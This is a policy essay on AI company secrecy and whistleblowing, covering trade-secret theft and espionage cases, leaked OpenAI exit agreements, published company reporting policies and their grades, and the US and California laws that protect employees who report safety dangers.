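The Ding case supports both the security and the commercial reasons for secrecy. Ding wanted to use Google's technology in China, and a Chinese company would have gained from it. Google also had business reasons to guard the files, since some of the chip designs were meant to give it an edge over Amazon and Microsoft. Prosecutors bring such cases outside AI too. Engadget mentions three former Apple employees charged with stealing secrets about the company's planned car and passing them to companies in China.

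Tenting might have limited what Ding could collect, and better monitoring might have caught him sooner. But he took files in bulk for his own business and never claimed to be reporting a danger. His case is a good reason to monitor large uploads, but it has little bearing on whether an engineer should be free to tell a regulator that someone skipped a test.

### Theft without an insider

In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took proprietary information about how the company develops its technology. Cade Metz reported in The New York Times in July 2024 that the hacker read discussions in an online employee forum but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives told staff about the breach in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.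 Nobody has publicly linked the intrusion to China, and no public prosecution followed.

OpenAI's employees therefore knew about a serious security failure for more than a year before the public did. An employee would have had to reveal confidential information to tell a reporter about it, even though she could have left out the technical secrets, which the hacker already had.

The complaint against DeepSeek concerns distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The copier opens accounts with an AI company, sends the company's model a great many questions, and trains its own model to imitate the answers. It never sees the original model's weights. Companies also often distil their own models. Google, for example, distils its large Gemini models into smaller ones that are faster and cheaper to run.

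In 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all published claims that Chinese companies had distilled their models. Anthropic's was the most detailed. According to Toner, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million interactions. That averages roughly 670 interactions per account, and an account with that little traffic may look much like an ordinary customer's.

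This breached the companies' terms of service, which is a contractual matter. Toner thinks distillation might also count as acquiring trade secrets by improper means if it lets a developer recreate a competitor's training data. McKay points out that it would be hard to prove what DeepSeek did, because the company published its finished model but not its training data. DeepSeek had not commented on the claims when the Financial Times reported on them in 2025.

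Toner thinks there is strong evidence that Chinese companies use distillation, but she says it isn't clear how much this helps them. Distillation can speed up or replace some stages of training, but it can't be used to steal a whole model. She also warns against assuming that Chinese progress comes only from theft, since Chinese researchers are innovative.

Tents and fingerprint scanners do not stop distillation, because the copier uses the same service as paying customers. If OpenAI had wanted only to stop distillation, it would have watched its customers more closely rather than its researchers. DeepSeek's conduct is therefore only an indirect reason to restrict OpenAI's staff. It may have convinced the company that a Chinese competitor was close behind and willing to copy, and so might try to recruit an employee next.

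Hackers can also target AI companies' suppliers. In April 2026 they took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which provides training data to leading American AI companies. Toner thinks developers could use much of it to train advanced models. Stricter rules for staff at OpenAI or Anthropic would not have protected Mercor's computers.

### The bugged conference room

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI's search team found a recording device in an executive conference room in San Francisco. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), someone had wrapped the device in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television about two days earlier. Executives often used the room to discuss confidential research and the company's dealings with government.

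On 9 October, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with using a device to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. OpenAI fired him the same day. It said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, according to Khaleej Times' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office* (2026).

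Senior officials quickly treated the arrest as a matter of national security. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said it showed why winning the global race for superintelligence was "a national security prerogative". The complaint did not accuse Alfozan of spying for anyone. Prosecutors later cited his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who had tried to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* reports that prosecutors had not settled on whether his motive was to advance his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both.

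In a filing on 23 November, the US government said it had found hundreds of audio files on the computer of Alfozan, the detained former OpenAI engineer. Dozens were recorded at OpenAI throughout September, and many of those included discussions of possible trade secrets. He also seemed to have uploaded some recordings to Dropbox. His lawyer had argued in a filing on 20 November that Alfozan had no special or covert ties to the Saudi government and had given investigators access to his phone, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026).

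Shortly before a bail hearing on 24 November, prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that the engineer had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. But at the hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse agreed to release him on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said, as quoted in The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*.

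Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and the court set his trial for 20 January 2027. On 3 December 2026 prosecutors were due to ask a judge to return him to custody, arguing that his Saudi ties gave him a reason to flee, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026).

If the allegations are true, OpenAI needed its bug sweeps, and needed them sooner, because the recordings began weeks before the team found the device. The alleged foreign connection is with Saudi Arabia, not China. Saudi Arabia has used insiders at an American technology company before. In 2022, a jury found a former Twitter employee guilty of spying for Saudi officials who wanted to identify their critics.

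None of these cases is public proof that an employee of an AI company knowingly passed secrets to the Chinese government. That is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because skilled spies avoid getting caught and companies may not disclose the ones they catch. Google took over a year to catch Ding, even though he was an amateur. But none of the known thefts began with a safety warning, and a rule against discussing failed tests wouldn't have prevented any of them.

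### China in the companies' arguments

In February 2025 the White House asked for advice on its AI policy plan. OpenAI replied in March that America was ahead, but that DeepSeek had shown the lead was "not wide" and was narrowing. Anthropic asked for faster security clearances for AI company staff and closer contact between the companies and the intelligence agencies. The Decoder reports that both companies warned the government about DeepSeek's R1 model, citing the Chinese state's involvement and DeepSeek's wide access to data. In 2026 OpenAI sent a letter about the Chinese threat to the House committee on strategic competition with the Chinese Communist Party.

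Such arguments can treat safety and security as compatible. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the same House committee in June 2025 that America could win the race to build powerful AI but also had to make it safe. An Anthropic employee could take his statement as a reason to report a skipped test.

The companies address these filings to politicians and usually ask for something that has little to do with staff talking to outsiders, such as tighter controls on chip exports. The filings show that the companies find the China argument useful, but not that it keeps employees quiet. Employees will often hear the argument from their own executives.

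Chinese companies have security rules too. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek requires some employees to hand in their passports, and that China has advised AI professionals to avoid travelling to the United States unless absolutely necessary.

### Whom the vetting falls on

A company protecting its commercial secrets has as much reason to worry about an engineer leaving for an American competitor as about one leaving for DeepSeek. If it also fears Chinese espionage, it has an extra reason to look at where employees were born, where their relatives live and whom they know abroad. This is one way national-security concerns could add to the scrutiny that comes with ordinary commercial secrecy, and the added scrutiny would fall mostly on staff of Chinese or other Asian origin.

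In 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage. It ended the programme in February 2022, after complaints that investigators were singling out scientists of Chinese descent. The official who announced the decision said he had found no evidence of bias, but that the programme had helped create a harmful perception of it.

Toner wants to make closer vetting easier and says that state employment law may currently discourage it. But she asks for "a scalpel" rather than "a sledgehammer of anti-immigrant measures", because foreign nationals contribute so much to American AI. The targeted measures she wants would identify particular people who should not have access to the most sensitive secrets and keep track of those who have it.

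Birthplace is a poor filter for finding people who would steal secrets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 400 engineers born in China, of whom two would steal secrets, and 3,600 others, of whom six would. The rate is three times higher among the Chinese-born engineers, but a company that investigated only them would put 398 innocent people under suspicion and miss six of the eight thieves. Monitoring everyone who can access the weights would be fairer and would also cover people like Alfozan.

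SiliconANGLE and OODA Loop report that OpenAI tightened its vetting, but neither reports what the company checks or how it addresses concerns about discrimination. Without clear criteria, an employee from China can't tell which of her ordinary contacts might look suspicious.

Reporting a danger is also riskier for her than for her American-born colleague. Investigators might mistake her message to an outside researcher for espionage. If her visa depends on her job, losing the job could also force her to leave the country. She may therefore stay silent about a problem that her colleague would report, even though both have signed the same contract.

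### What each control does to a thief and to a whistleblower

Most measures that protect model weights would barely affect an employee who wants to describe a danger in her own words. The measures most likely to deter her are those that limit what she knows or make what she says easier to trace.

| Control | Theft it hinders | Effect on someone who wants to report a danger |
|---|---|---|
| Information tenting | An insider collecting secrets from many projects | She may see only part of the problem, and few other people could be the source of her report |
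| Offline computers and blocked outbound connections | Copying weights or code to an outside server | She can't easily send documents out, but can still describe what she saw |
| Limits on how fast data can leave | Copying very large files, above all the weights | Almost none, because a written warning is tiny |
| Two people to authorise access to the weights | One insider taking the weights alone | Almost none, unless she needs to run the model to confirm the danger |
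| Fingerprint scans and entry records | Intruders and staff entering restricted rooms | The records could show that she was in the room where she learned of the problem |
| Monitoring of uploads and devices | Bulk copying such as Ding's | Investigators may find her messages to a regulator or evaluator, so she may not write them |
| Vetting of staff | Recruitment by a foreign state or a competitor | Staff with foreign ties may fear that any outside contact looks like spying |
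| Searches for hidden recorders | Eavesdropping on meetings | Little, unless she secretly records a meeting as evidence |
| Watching customers' accounts | Distillation | Almost none for staff, but it may obstruct outside researchers who test the model |

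## What the contracts and company policies say

Companies rarely publish the contracts their employees sign, so outsiders know the terms mostly from leaks and from policies the companies chose to release. The most detailed leak concerned OpenAI. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper wrote in Vox about the papers OpenAI gave to departing staff, and Vox followed up with leaked documents a few days later.

### OpenAI's exit papers

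The exit papers included a general release, in which a departing employee gives up legal claims against the company, and a non-disparagement clause with no end date. Piper, quoted in Willison (2024), wrote that the agreement barred former employees from criticising OpenAI "for the rest of their lives", and that even acknowledging the agreement would breach it. A former employee who stayed silent therefore couldn't explain why. Her colleagues couldn't learn from her what they would have to sign when they left, and a journalist couldn't tell whether she had no criticism or wasn't allowed to voice it.

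The termination letter set the 60-day deadline that Kokotajlo described. Anyone with vested units was "required to sign a release of claims agreement" within that time to keep them, according to the Vox report quoted by the blog mhlakhani (2024). Employees who signed and later broke the agreement could also lose their equity. The employment lawyer Chambord Benton-Hayes told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual", as Business Insider reported.

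Employees who signed OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement got nothing in return except equity they had already earned. In contract law, a promise usually binds someone only if she receives something for it, so a former employee might have argued that the agreement was void. But she would have had to argue this against OpenAI while her shares were at stake.

The duty of confidentiality and the non-disparagement clause together prevented former employees from saying much besides praise about OpenAI's safety work to anyone outside the company.

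Kokotajlo refused to sign. He stood to lose nearly $2 million in vested equity, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after the press covered the story. The threat did not work on everyone, but we can't tell from his case how often it did, because the people who signed also promised not to mention it.

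Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised the day after Piper's first report. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his statement. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He also said he had not known about the provision but should have.

The leaked documents raised doubts about Altman's claim that he hadn't known. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed the letter with the 60-day deadline, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. In April 2023 Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that handled OpenAI's equity, which Piper wrote gave that company near-arbitrary powers. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* took the documents as a sign that Altman did know. His signature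 doesn't prove that he read the papers, though departing employees faced the same terms either way.

According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI employees who raise concerns, OpenAI then dropped non-disparagement clauses from future contracts and released former employees from theirs, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other. Bullock and Arnold point out that this didn't change the law. OpenAI had been free to propose such terms, and any other AI company could still do so.

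### The complaint to the SEC

In a letter dated 1 July 2024, whistleblowers told the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, that they had recently filed a formal complaint about OpenAI's agreements. They asked the SEC to enforce its rules against non-disclosure agreements that discourage people from going to regulators, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Senator Chuck Grassley, whose office released the letter, said OpenAI's practices appeared to have a chilling effect on whistleblowers' right to speak up and to be paid for protected disclosures.

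The complaint went further than the earlier press reports because it concerned what employees could tell the government. WhatJobs' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File SEC Complaint Over Safety Risks* reports the allegation that the agreements made no exception for reporting securities violations. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* reports that one whistleblower told The Washington Post the contracts sent a message that the company did not want employees "talking to federal regulators". OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms from its departure process.

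Both accounts could be true. A company's policy may permit a report that its contract appears to forbid. An employee who reads both documents has to guess which one the company will follow, and she may lose her equity if she guesses wrong.

The Information later mentioned the request for an investigation but did not report a result. The SEC normally keeps its investigations confidential, so it may have opened and closed one without announcing it.

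### OpenAI's policy in 2026

OpenAI published a three-page policy on raising concerns in October 2024 and replaced it with a 13-page version in January 2026. The current *Raising Concerns Policy* (OpenAI, 2026) separates misconduct from AI safety concerns. Misconduct means breaking a law or a company policy, or endangering people at work. A safety concern is any good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. An employee needs only a reasonable belief, so she doesn't break the policy if she turns out to be wrong.

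Under OpenAI's own rules, employees are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority", including regulators, the police, Congress and California's attorney general, and need not tell the company first. For the government column of the grid, those rules therefore permit employees to share both opinions and non-public facts about safety. For example, they allow an engineer to report a skipped test to the attorney general.

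She is not allowed to tell a reporter the same story. OpenAI lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties, "including media leaks", as an example of misconduct, which it expects staff to report. A colleague who learns that she spoke to a newspaper is therefore expected to report her through the same channels she could have used to report the test.

An appendix for the European Union says the law may protect an employee who goes public if earlier reports brought no action in time, if the danger to the public is imminent or manifest, or if going to the authorities would expose the employee to retaliation or let someone destroy evidence. The policy has no such passage for the United States. An employee in an EU country covered by the appendix might be protected if she warned a newspaper of an imminent danger, while a colleague in San Francisco who did the same would be committing misconduct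 under the policy.

The freedom to report to public authorities doesn't extend to outside evaluators or safety groups, so an employee needs authorisation to tell one of them about the skipped test. OpenAI also counts unauthorised "alternative communication channels" as a security violation. Employees could break this rule by moving a discussion about risk into a private group chat, even if they tell outsiders nothing.

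OpenAI also handles the two kinds of report differently. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days, assigns investigators and normally gives an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, the compliance team consults experts and checks whether the right people made the decision with enough information. The team can pass the concern to senior leaders or a board committee, but OpenAI does not consider this review a formal investigation and sets no deadline for it. An engineer who thinks a model's safeguards are too weak may therefore learn only that the proper managers had already accepted them. If managers had deliberately skipped a test that company policy required, she could report this as misconduct and expect an investigation.

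On the web page that introduced the policy in January 2026, OpenAI distinguished raising concerns from revealing trade secrets. Revealing secrets "remains prohibited under confidentiality agreements for current and former employees", except in protected disclosures. The company gave the technology's implications for US national security as its reason, and said that other companies in the industry draw the same distinction.

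The national-security reason doesn't widen the ban, but an employee unsure whether a test result is a trade secret may now worry that disclosing it would harm her country as well as her employer.

### Criticism and confidential facts

The retreat from non-disparagement clauses freed employees to voice opinions, but they must still keep company information confidential. OpenAI confirmed this in a survey for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. OpenAI said its confidentiality clauses "could impact some forms of public disclosure" but make exceptions for reports inside the company or to regulators. It also said its agreements contain no non-disparagement clauses, except where an employee and the company have agreed not to criticise each other.

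A former OpenAI employee can now write that the company releases models too quickly. But she may breach her confidentiality agreement if she adds that the company cut a particular model's testing from six weeks to one and that figure isn't public.

### Anthropic's commitments

Anthropic had routinely put non-disparagement terms into severance agreements and into some contracts outside the United States. It began removing them in June 2024. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had never tied such terms to vested equity, and that anyone who had signed one was free to say so. Anthropic would still honour mutual agreements.

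The commitment is now in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage employees, candidates or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. Any non-disparagement clause it does offer must leave them free to raise those concerns and to reveal that the clause exists. This permits safety criticism in the top right cell of the grid. The commitment doesn't cover other criticism or release anyone from confidentiality.

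Staff can also report suspected breaches of the scaling policy, anonymously if they wish. Before version 3, reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. Version 3.0, which Anthropic describes as a comprehensive rewrite, took effect in February 2026. It keeps the channel and lets staff choose who receives a report, with options including an executive who doesn't report to the officer. If the report is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board receives quarterly updates.

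Anthropic strengthened its reporting channel but weakened some of the commitments the channel covers. The Future of Life Institute criticised version 3 of the scaling policy for retreating from Anthropic's commitment to pause development in dangerous circumstances. If the company continues development where only the old policy would have required a pause, an employee has no breach to report. AIWI notes that the published reporting policy covers only breaches of the scaling policy. Anthropic handles other misconduct under unpublished policies.

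Anthropic gives its staff another way to check the company's public statements. It publishes reports on the risks of its models, but removes some passages to protect trade secrets, public safety or privacy, or to comply with laws such as export controls. At least 200 employees receive the full version, and the company notes that they will be able to object if the public version leaves out too much. Because the removed passages remain confidential, an employee may tell the public that she thinks Anthropic removed too much, but may not reveal what it removed.

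### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

None of these three companies has published a full whistleblowing policy, so most of what outsiders know about their rules comes from the Future of Life Institute's survey and from more general company documents.

Google's code of conduct tells staff where they can raise concerns and promises no retaliation. Google gave the institute more detail in its survey response, and the institute's president, Max Tegmark, told Fortune (2025) that Google's openness about its whistleblower policy was an improvement. In July 2026 the institute gave Google 9 points out of 10 for making clear that NDAs and non-disparagement agreements cannot prevent whistleblowing about safety. In October some of Google DeepMind's British researchers discovered the lifetime ban on criticism in their contracts. A general exception for safety reports can coexist with such a ban, but an employee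 who reads only her contract won't know about the exception.

Meta's code of conduct mentions a whistleblower policy that outsiders cannot read. The company told the institute that it was developing a procedure for confidentially or anonymously reporting catastrophic risks and breaches of its AI safety framework. Reports would go to an internal governance body, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk. Meta received no points on whether it exempts safety reports from its NDAs or non-disparagement agreements.

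Meta has also enforced a non-disparagement agreement. An emergency arbitration ruling forbids Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, to promote her memoir about working there or disparage the company, and she faces a $50,000 fine for each breach. Her case did not concern AI safety, but Meta's AI researchers can see from it that the company will enforce such an agreement.

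xAI has stated that its employees may go to government agencies about "imminent threats to public safety". A researcher who expects a danger in two years' time, or who has found a skipped test that has not yet hurt anyone, can't be sure that this includes her. xAI answered the institute's survey in 2025 but not in 2026.

All five companies have told staff or the institute that employees can raise concerns internally. The table shows what an employee may tell others under each company's rules, as far as outsiders know them. None invites employees to share technical secrets outside the company, though the law may protect some disclosures that contain those secrets.

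| | A government body | An outside evaluator or safety group | The press or public |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | Open for opinions and safety facts | Open for opinions; confidential facts need authorisation | Open for opinions; closed for confidential facts, with narrow exceptions in the EU |
| **Anthropic** | Open for opinions and safety facts | Open for safety criticism; the institute also credits it with protecting reports to outside safety bodies | Open for safety criticism; no stated protection for confidential facts |
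| **Google DeepMind** | Open, according to its survey response | Apparently open for reports of AI risk, but the policy isn't public | Unclear: the institute credits it with protecting disclosure as a last resort, but some British contracts ban criticism |
| **Meta** | Probably open, though the institute found no explicit exception to its NDAs | Unclear | Closed for people bound by non-disparagement agreements; otherwise unclear |
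| **xAI** | Open for imminent threats to public safety; otherwise unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

### The campaign for publication and the grades

On 30 July 2025 AIWI began a campaign to make AI companies publish their whistleblowing policies. OpenAI was then the only frontier AI company that had done so, according to the Whistleblowing International Network (WIN, 2025), which supported the campaign. AIWI's *AI Companies* asked for complete documents that explain whom the company protects, what they can report and to whom, how the company investigates, and what rights employees have to report outside the company. More than 35 signatories joined. Anthropic later published its policy on reporting breaches of its scaling policy.

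Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that an unnamed company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that OpenAI's new policy at least partly addressed 8 of the 13 recommendations AIWI had made about the old one. It called the policy the most comprehensive of any frontier AI company's. But employees still had no stated right of appeal, and it wasn't clear how independent the compliance team was from executives and lawyers. OpenAI had told AIWI that it was already revising the policy before it received the recommendations, so AIWI can't take credit for all the improvements.

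The Future of Life Institute grades more companies and uses a fixed set of criteria. It scores each whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items, which it groups into five areas:

- how people can report, and who may do so
- protection from retaliation
- how the company investigates
- how it checks that the system works
- provisions specific to AI safety

The institute gives zero points where it has no information. A panel of seven experts then grades each company on governance and accountability as a whole. The panel also considers the company's legal structure, how open it is about its whistleblowing policy and how it has treated people who spoke up. The results of July 2026 include the following:

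| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for policy quality | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Safety exceptions to NDAs and non-disparagement agreements | 9 | 9 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Protection for going to the media as a last resort | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Measuring whether the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Panel's grade for governance and accountability | B | C- | C | D+ | F |

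The small differences between the top scores mean little. For example, the institute gave OpenAI no points for letting investigators exchange messages with someone who reports anonymously, although OpenAI's policy provides for this. Full points for this item would raise OpenAI's average from 5.4 to about 5.6, level with Google's. Google's score rests largely on survey answers that outsiders can't check against a published policy.

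xAI's score of 1.0 partly reflects how little it discloses. The company may have better rules than outsiders can see. But an applicant deciding whether to work there can't see them either.

Anthropic's scores of 9 and 0 in the table differ because one concerns criticism and the other concerns disclosing confidential facts. The company does not protect someone who gives a newspaper confidential evidence after every other channel has failed, although such protection was the fourth demand of the Right to Warn letter.

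### The rule and its use

Employees can cite a published policy if the company breaks it. If OpenAI disciplined an engineer for going to the attorney general, she could quote the sentence that allowed her to go, but she might still lose in court. AIWI warns that internal policies create no enforceable rights unless they explicitly say so, and that American technology companies usually keep the power to dismiss staff at will. Her protection may instead come from a statute, or from the embarrassment that a broken promise would cause the company.

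The text can't show whether employees trust the channel or what happens to those who use it. The institute's reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta fell short of their policies. The reviewers relied on public cases, which leave out reports that a company handled well and employees who never dared to report.

AIWI cites a finding by Kohn and colleagues that over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involve people who had reported internally. That may be because most whistleblowers start inside the company, rather than because internal reporting is riskier. If 95 of every 100 whistleblowers report internally and all face the same risk of retaliation, about 95% of the retaliation cases will involve internal reports. To compare the risks, one would need to know how many people used each route without suffering retaliation.

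Companies could publish some of these numbers. The institute looks for the outcomes of reports, the share made anonymously, the time taken to investigate and the number of retaliation complaints. It graded nine companies and gave all of them zero for tracking such things. A count of reports alone would not be enough. If a company with 3,000 employees received two safety reports in a year, its staff might have seen few dangers, settled most of them in ordinary meetings, or been afraid to write them down. An anonymous staff survey could help distinguish these explanations. The institute suggests that, as a mark of good practice, at least 70% of staff should agree they can raise safety concerns without fear.

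## Where the law overrides a confidentiality agreement

An employee may have to rely on the law, because her company's whistleblowing policy may give her no enforceable rights. A confidentiality agreement can't lawfully stop every report, but no American law protects everyone who reports a danger at a private company. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes a patchwork of statutes, court doctrines and company policies, with no federal statute that protects private-sector whistleblowers by default.

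An employee who reports a danger risks both a lawsuit and dismissal, and some laws remove only one of these risks. Most American employers can dismiss staff without giving a reason, unless their reason is one the law forbids. A company that cannot sue an engineer for giving a trade secret to a prosecutor may therefore still be free to fire her for it.

The table lists the main American rules. They apply to commercial secrets in the same way whether the company fears China or a competitor, but classified information has its own rules.

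| Rule | Whom it covers | What they may report | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SEC Rule 21F-17** | Anyone, at listed and private companies | A possible breach of securities law | The SEC | The SEC can fine the company |
| **Sarbanes-Oxley Act** | Staff of listed companies and their contractors | Fraud on shareholders, some other frauds and breaches of SEC rules | Federal agencies, Congress, managers and internal investigators | The job back, lost pay and legal costs |
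| **Defend Trade Secrets Act** | Any individual, including contractors | A trade secret, in order to report a suspected breach of law | Officials or a lawyer, in confidence; a court, under seal | Immunity from trade-secret claims, but no protection from dismissal |
| **California Labor Code 1102.5** | Employees in California | A breach of any statute, rule or regulation | Government agencies, managers and colleagues who can investigate | Damages, legal fees and a penalty of up to $10,000 |
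| **California's SB 53** | Staff of frontier developers who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | A catastrophic danger or a breach of the law's safety rules | The attorney general, federal authorities, managers and covered colleagues who can investigate | Court orders and legal fees, with no explicit right to damages |
| **National Labor Relations Act, section 7** | Most private-sector employees, but not supervisors | Working conditions, when employees act together | Colleagues, unions, agencies and sometimes the press | The job back and lost pay |

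### Securities law

Rule 21F-17 forbids any action to impede a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law, expressly including enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also applies to private companies, because they too sell shares to investors and can defraud them.

In September 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy technology company, $225,000 under this rule. Monolith's separation agreements let departing employees file complaints with government agencies but made them give up any whistleblower award. The SEC pays these awards, worth 10% to 30% of what it collects, to people whose information leads to a large penalty. It treated the loss of this incentive as an obstacle to reporting. A company can therefore break the rule by putting such a clause in a contract, even if nobody shows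 that it silenced anyone.

*Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2024 complaint about OpenAI's agreements alleged a similar waiver. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Press Release SEC AI Whistleblower Complaint* (2024) also lists a requirement that employees get OpenAI's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities.

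Skipping a safety test isn't in itself a securities violation, but the complaint argued that a company that breaks its public safety commitments has misled its investors. Wilson and colleagues point out that, under this argument, a company that made no commitments could build a dangerous model and its employees would have nothing to report.

Employees cannot sue under Rule 21F-17 themselves. An employee who is fired for reporting a violation to the SEC can sue under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, to get her job back and receive double her lost pay. But the Supreme Court ruled in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that she must have reported to the SEC before the retaliation. If an engineer tells only her manager that the company is misleading investors, and the manager fires her for it, she cannot sue under Dodd-Frank.

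The Sarbanes-Oxley Act would help her if the company were listed, because it also protects reports to managers. It already covered American staff at Meta and at Google DeepMind, whose parent company, Alphabet, is listed. According to Zvi, who writes the blog thezvi, Anthropic held its initial public offering in November 2026, which appears to have brought its staff under the Act too. Listing also gives employees more to report, because a listed company regularly describes its risks to shareholders, and a deliberately false statement about safety testing could be fraud.

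However, Sarbanes-Oxley doesn't protect leaks to the press. In 2007 two Boeing auditors, Nicholas Tides and Matthew Neumann, told a Seattle newspaper about problems in the company's checks on its financial controls. Boeing fired them for breaking its rule on talking to the media. They argued that a newspaper story could bring the problems to the attention of Congress and regulators, which are on the act's list of recipients. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011) the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, rejected this argument because Congress had named particular recipients and had not included the press.

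### Trade secrets and public policy

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects a whistleblower who can't explain a problem without revealing a trade secret. Suppose an engineer has to describe part of a model's design to show a state official which test the company skipped. Under section 1833(b) of title 18 of the US Code, she is not liable under any federal or state trade-secret law if she discloses the secret in confidence and solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of law. She may also disclose it to her own lawyer on the same terms, which matters if she doesn't yet know whether the company has broken the law.

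Employers must mention this immunity in their confidentiality contracts or refer to a policy that explains it. A company that leaves it out can't claim extra damages or legal fees if it later sues that employee over a trade secret, but it pays no fine. The immunity doesn't cover breaking into files. The act refers only to trade-secret law, so the company could still try to sue for breach of contract.

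A judge in a contract case can refuse to enforce a confidentiality agreement if enforcing it would harm the public interest more than it would serve the company's. In *Lachman v. Sperry-Sun* (1972), a surveying company had agreed to keep its survey of an oil well confidential, but it found that the well ran under a neighbour's land and told the neighbour's side. A federal appeals court refused to make the company pay damages, because the agreement would have helped to hide a wrong. The company had not gone to a public authority, so this limit on contracts can sometimes help a person who tells a private party.

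The law protects an employee much less if she takes documents in bulk. Mary Cafasso, who worked for a defence contractor, copied about 11 gigabytes of its data before suing the company for defrauding the government. In 2011 the Ninth Circuit upheld the finding that she had breached her confidentiality agreement. The court wrote that even if it recognised a public-policy exception, she would have had to justify taking so much. An engineer who reports a skipped test in her own words is in a much stronger position than one who downloads the whole project folder.

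Employees can also sue over some dismissals that violate public policy. Richard Green inspected aircraft parts at a California company called Ralee Engineering and complained to managers that it was shipping parts that had failed inspection. Ralee later dismissed him. In 1998 California's supreme court let him sue, because federal aviation rules showed that the safety of those parts was a matter of public policy. Kohn thinks similar exceptions in about 45 states can protect people who warn of dangers that break no law. Wilson and colleagues are less hopeful, because courts have required the employee to identify a specific statutory violation. For years, AI engineers had no rules comparable to the aviation rules Green relied on.

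### California

California Labor Code section 1102.5 covers every employee in the state and every kind of legal violation, and an employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred. But it doesn't stop an employer from acting against someone who violates the confidentiality of trade secrets. An engineer who gives the attorney general a secret training method might therefore have trouble using section 1102.5 to challenge her dismissal, even if federal law protects her from a trade-secret suit. She avoids this problem if she can report the violation without disclosing the method.

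In mid-2025 Bullock and Arnold considered the main gap in the California statute to be its requirement to show a violation, since much dangerous conduct in AI was legal. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), which took effect in January 2026, narrowed this gap by making some of that conduct illegal. It requires a developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it, and bars the developer from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. A developer that skips a test required by its framework therefore breaks state law.

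SB 53 also directly protects employees, but only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping control and injuring someone. A member of the safety team would qualify, but an engineer who runs the computing cluster and hears that a test was skipped probably wouldn't. Section 1102.5 still covers her if she reports the skipped test, because the company has broken a state statute. The narrow definition in SB 53 therefore matters most when an employee reports a danger that doesn't involve breaking the law.

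To rely on this part of the statute, a covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a "specific and substantial danger." A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, escaping human control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so it doesn't cover an employee's concerns about a lawful military use.

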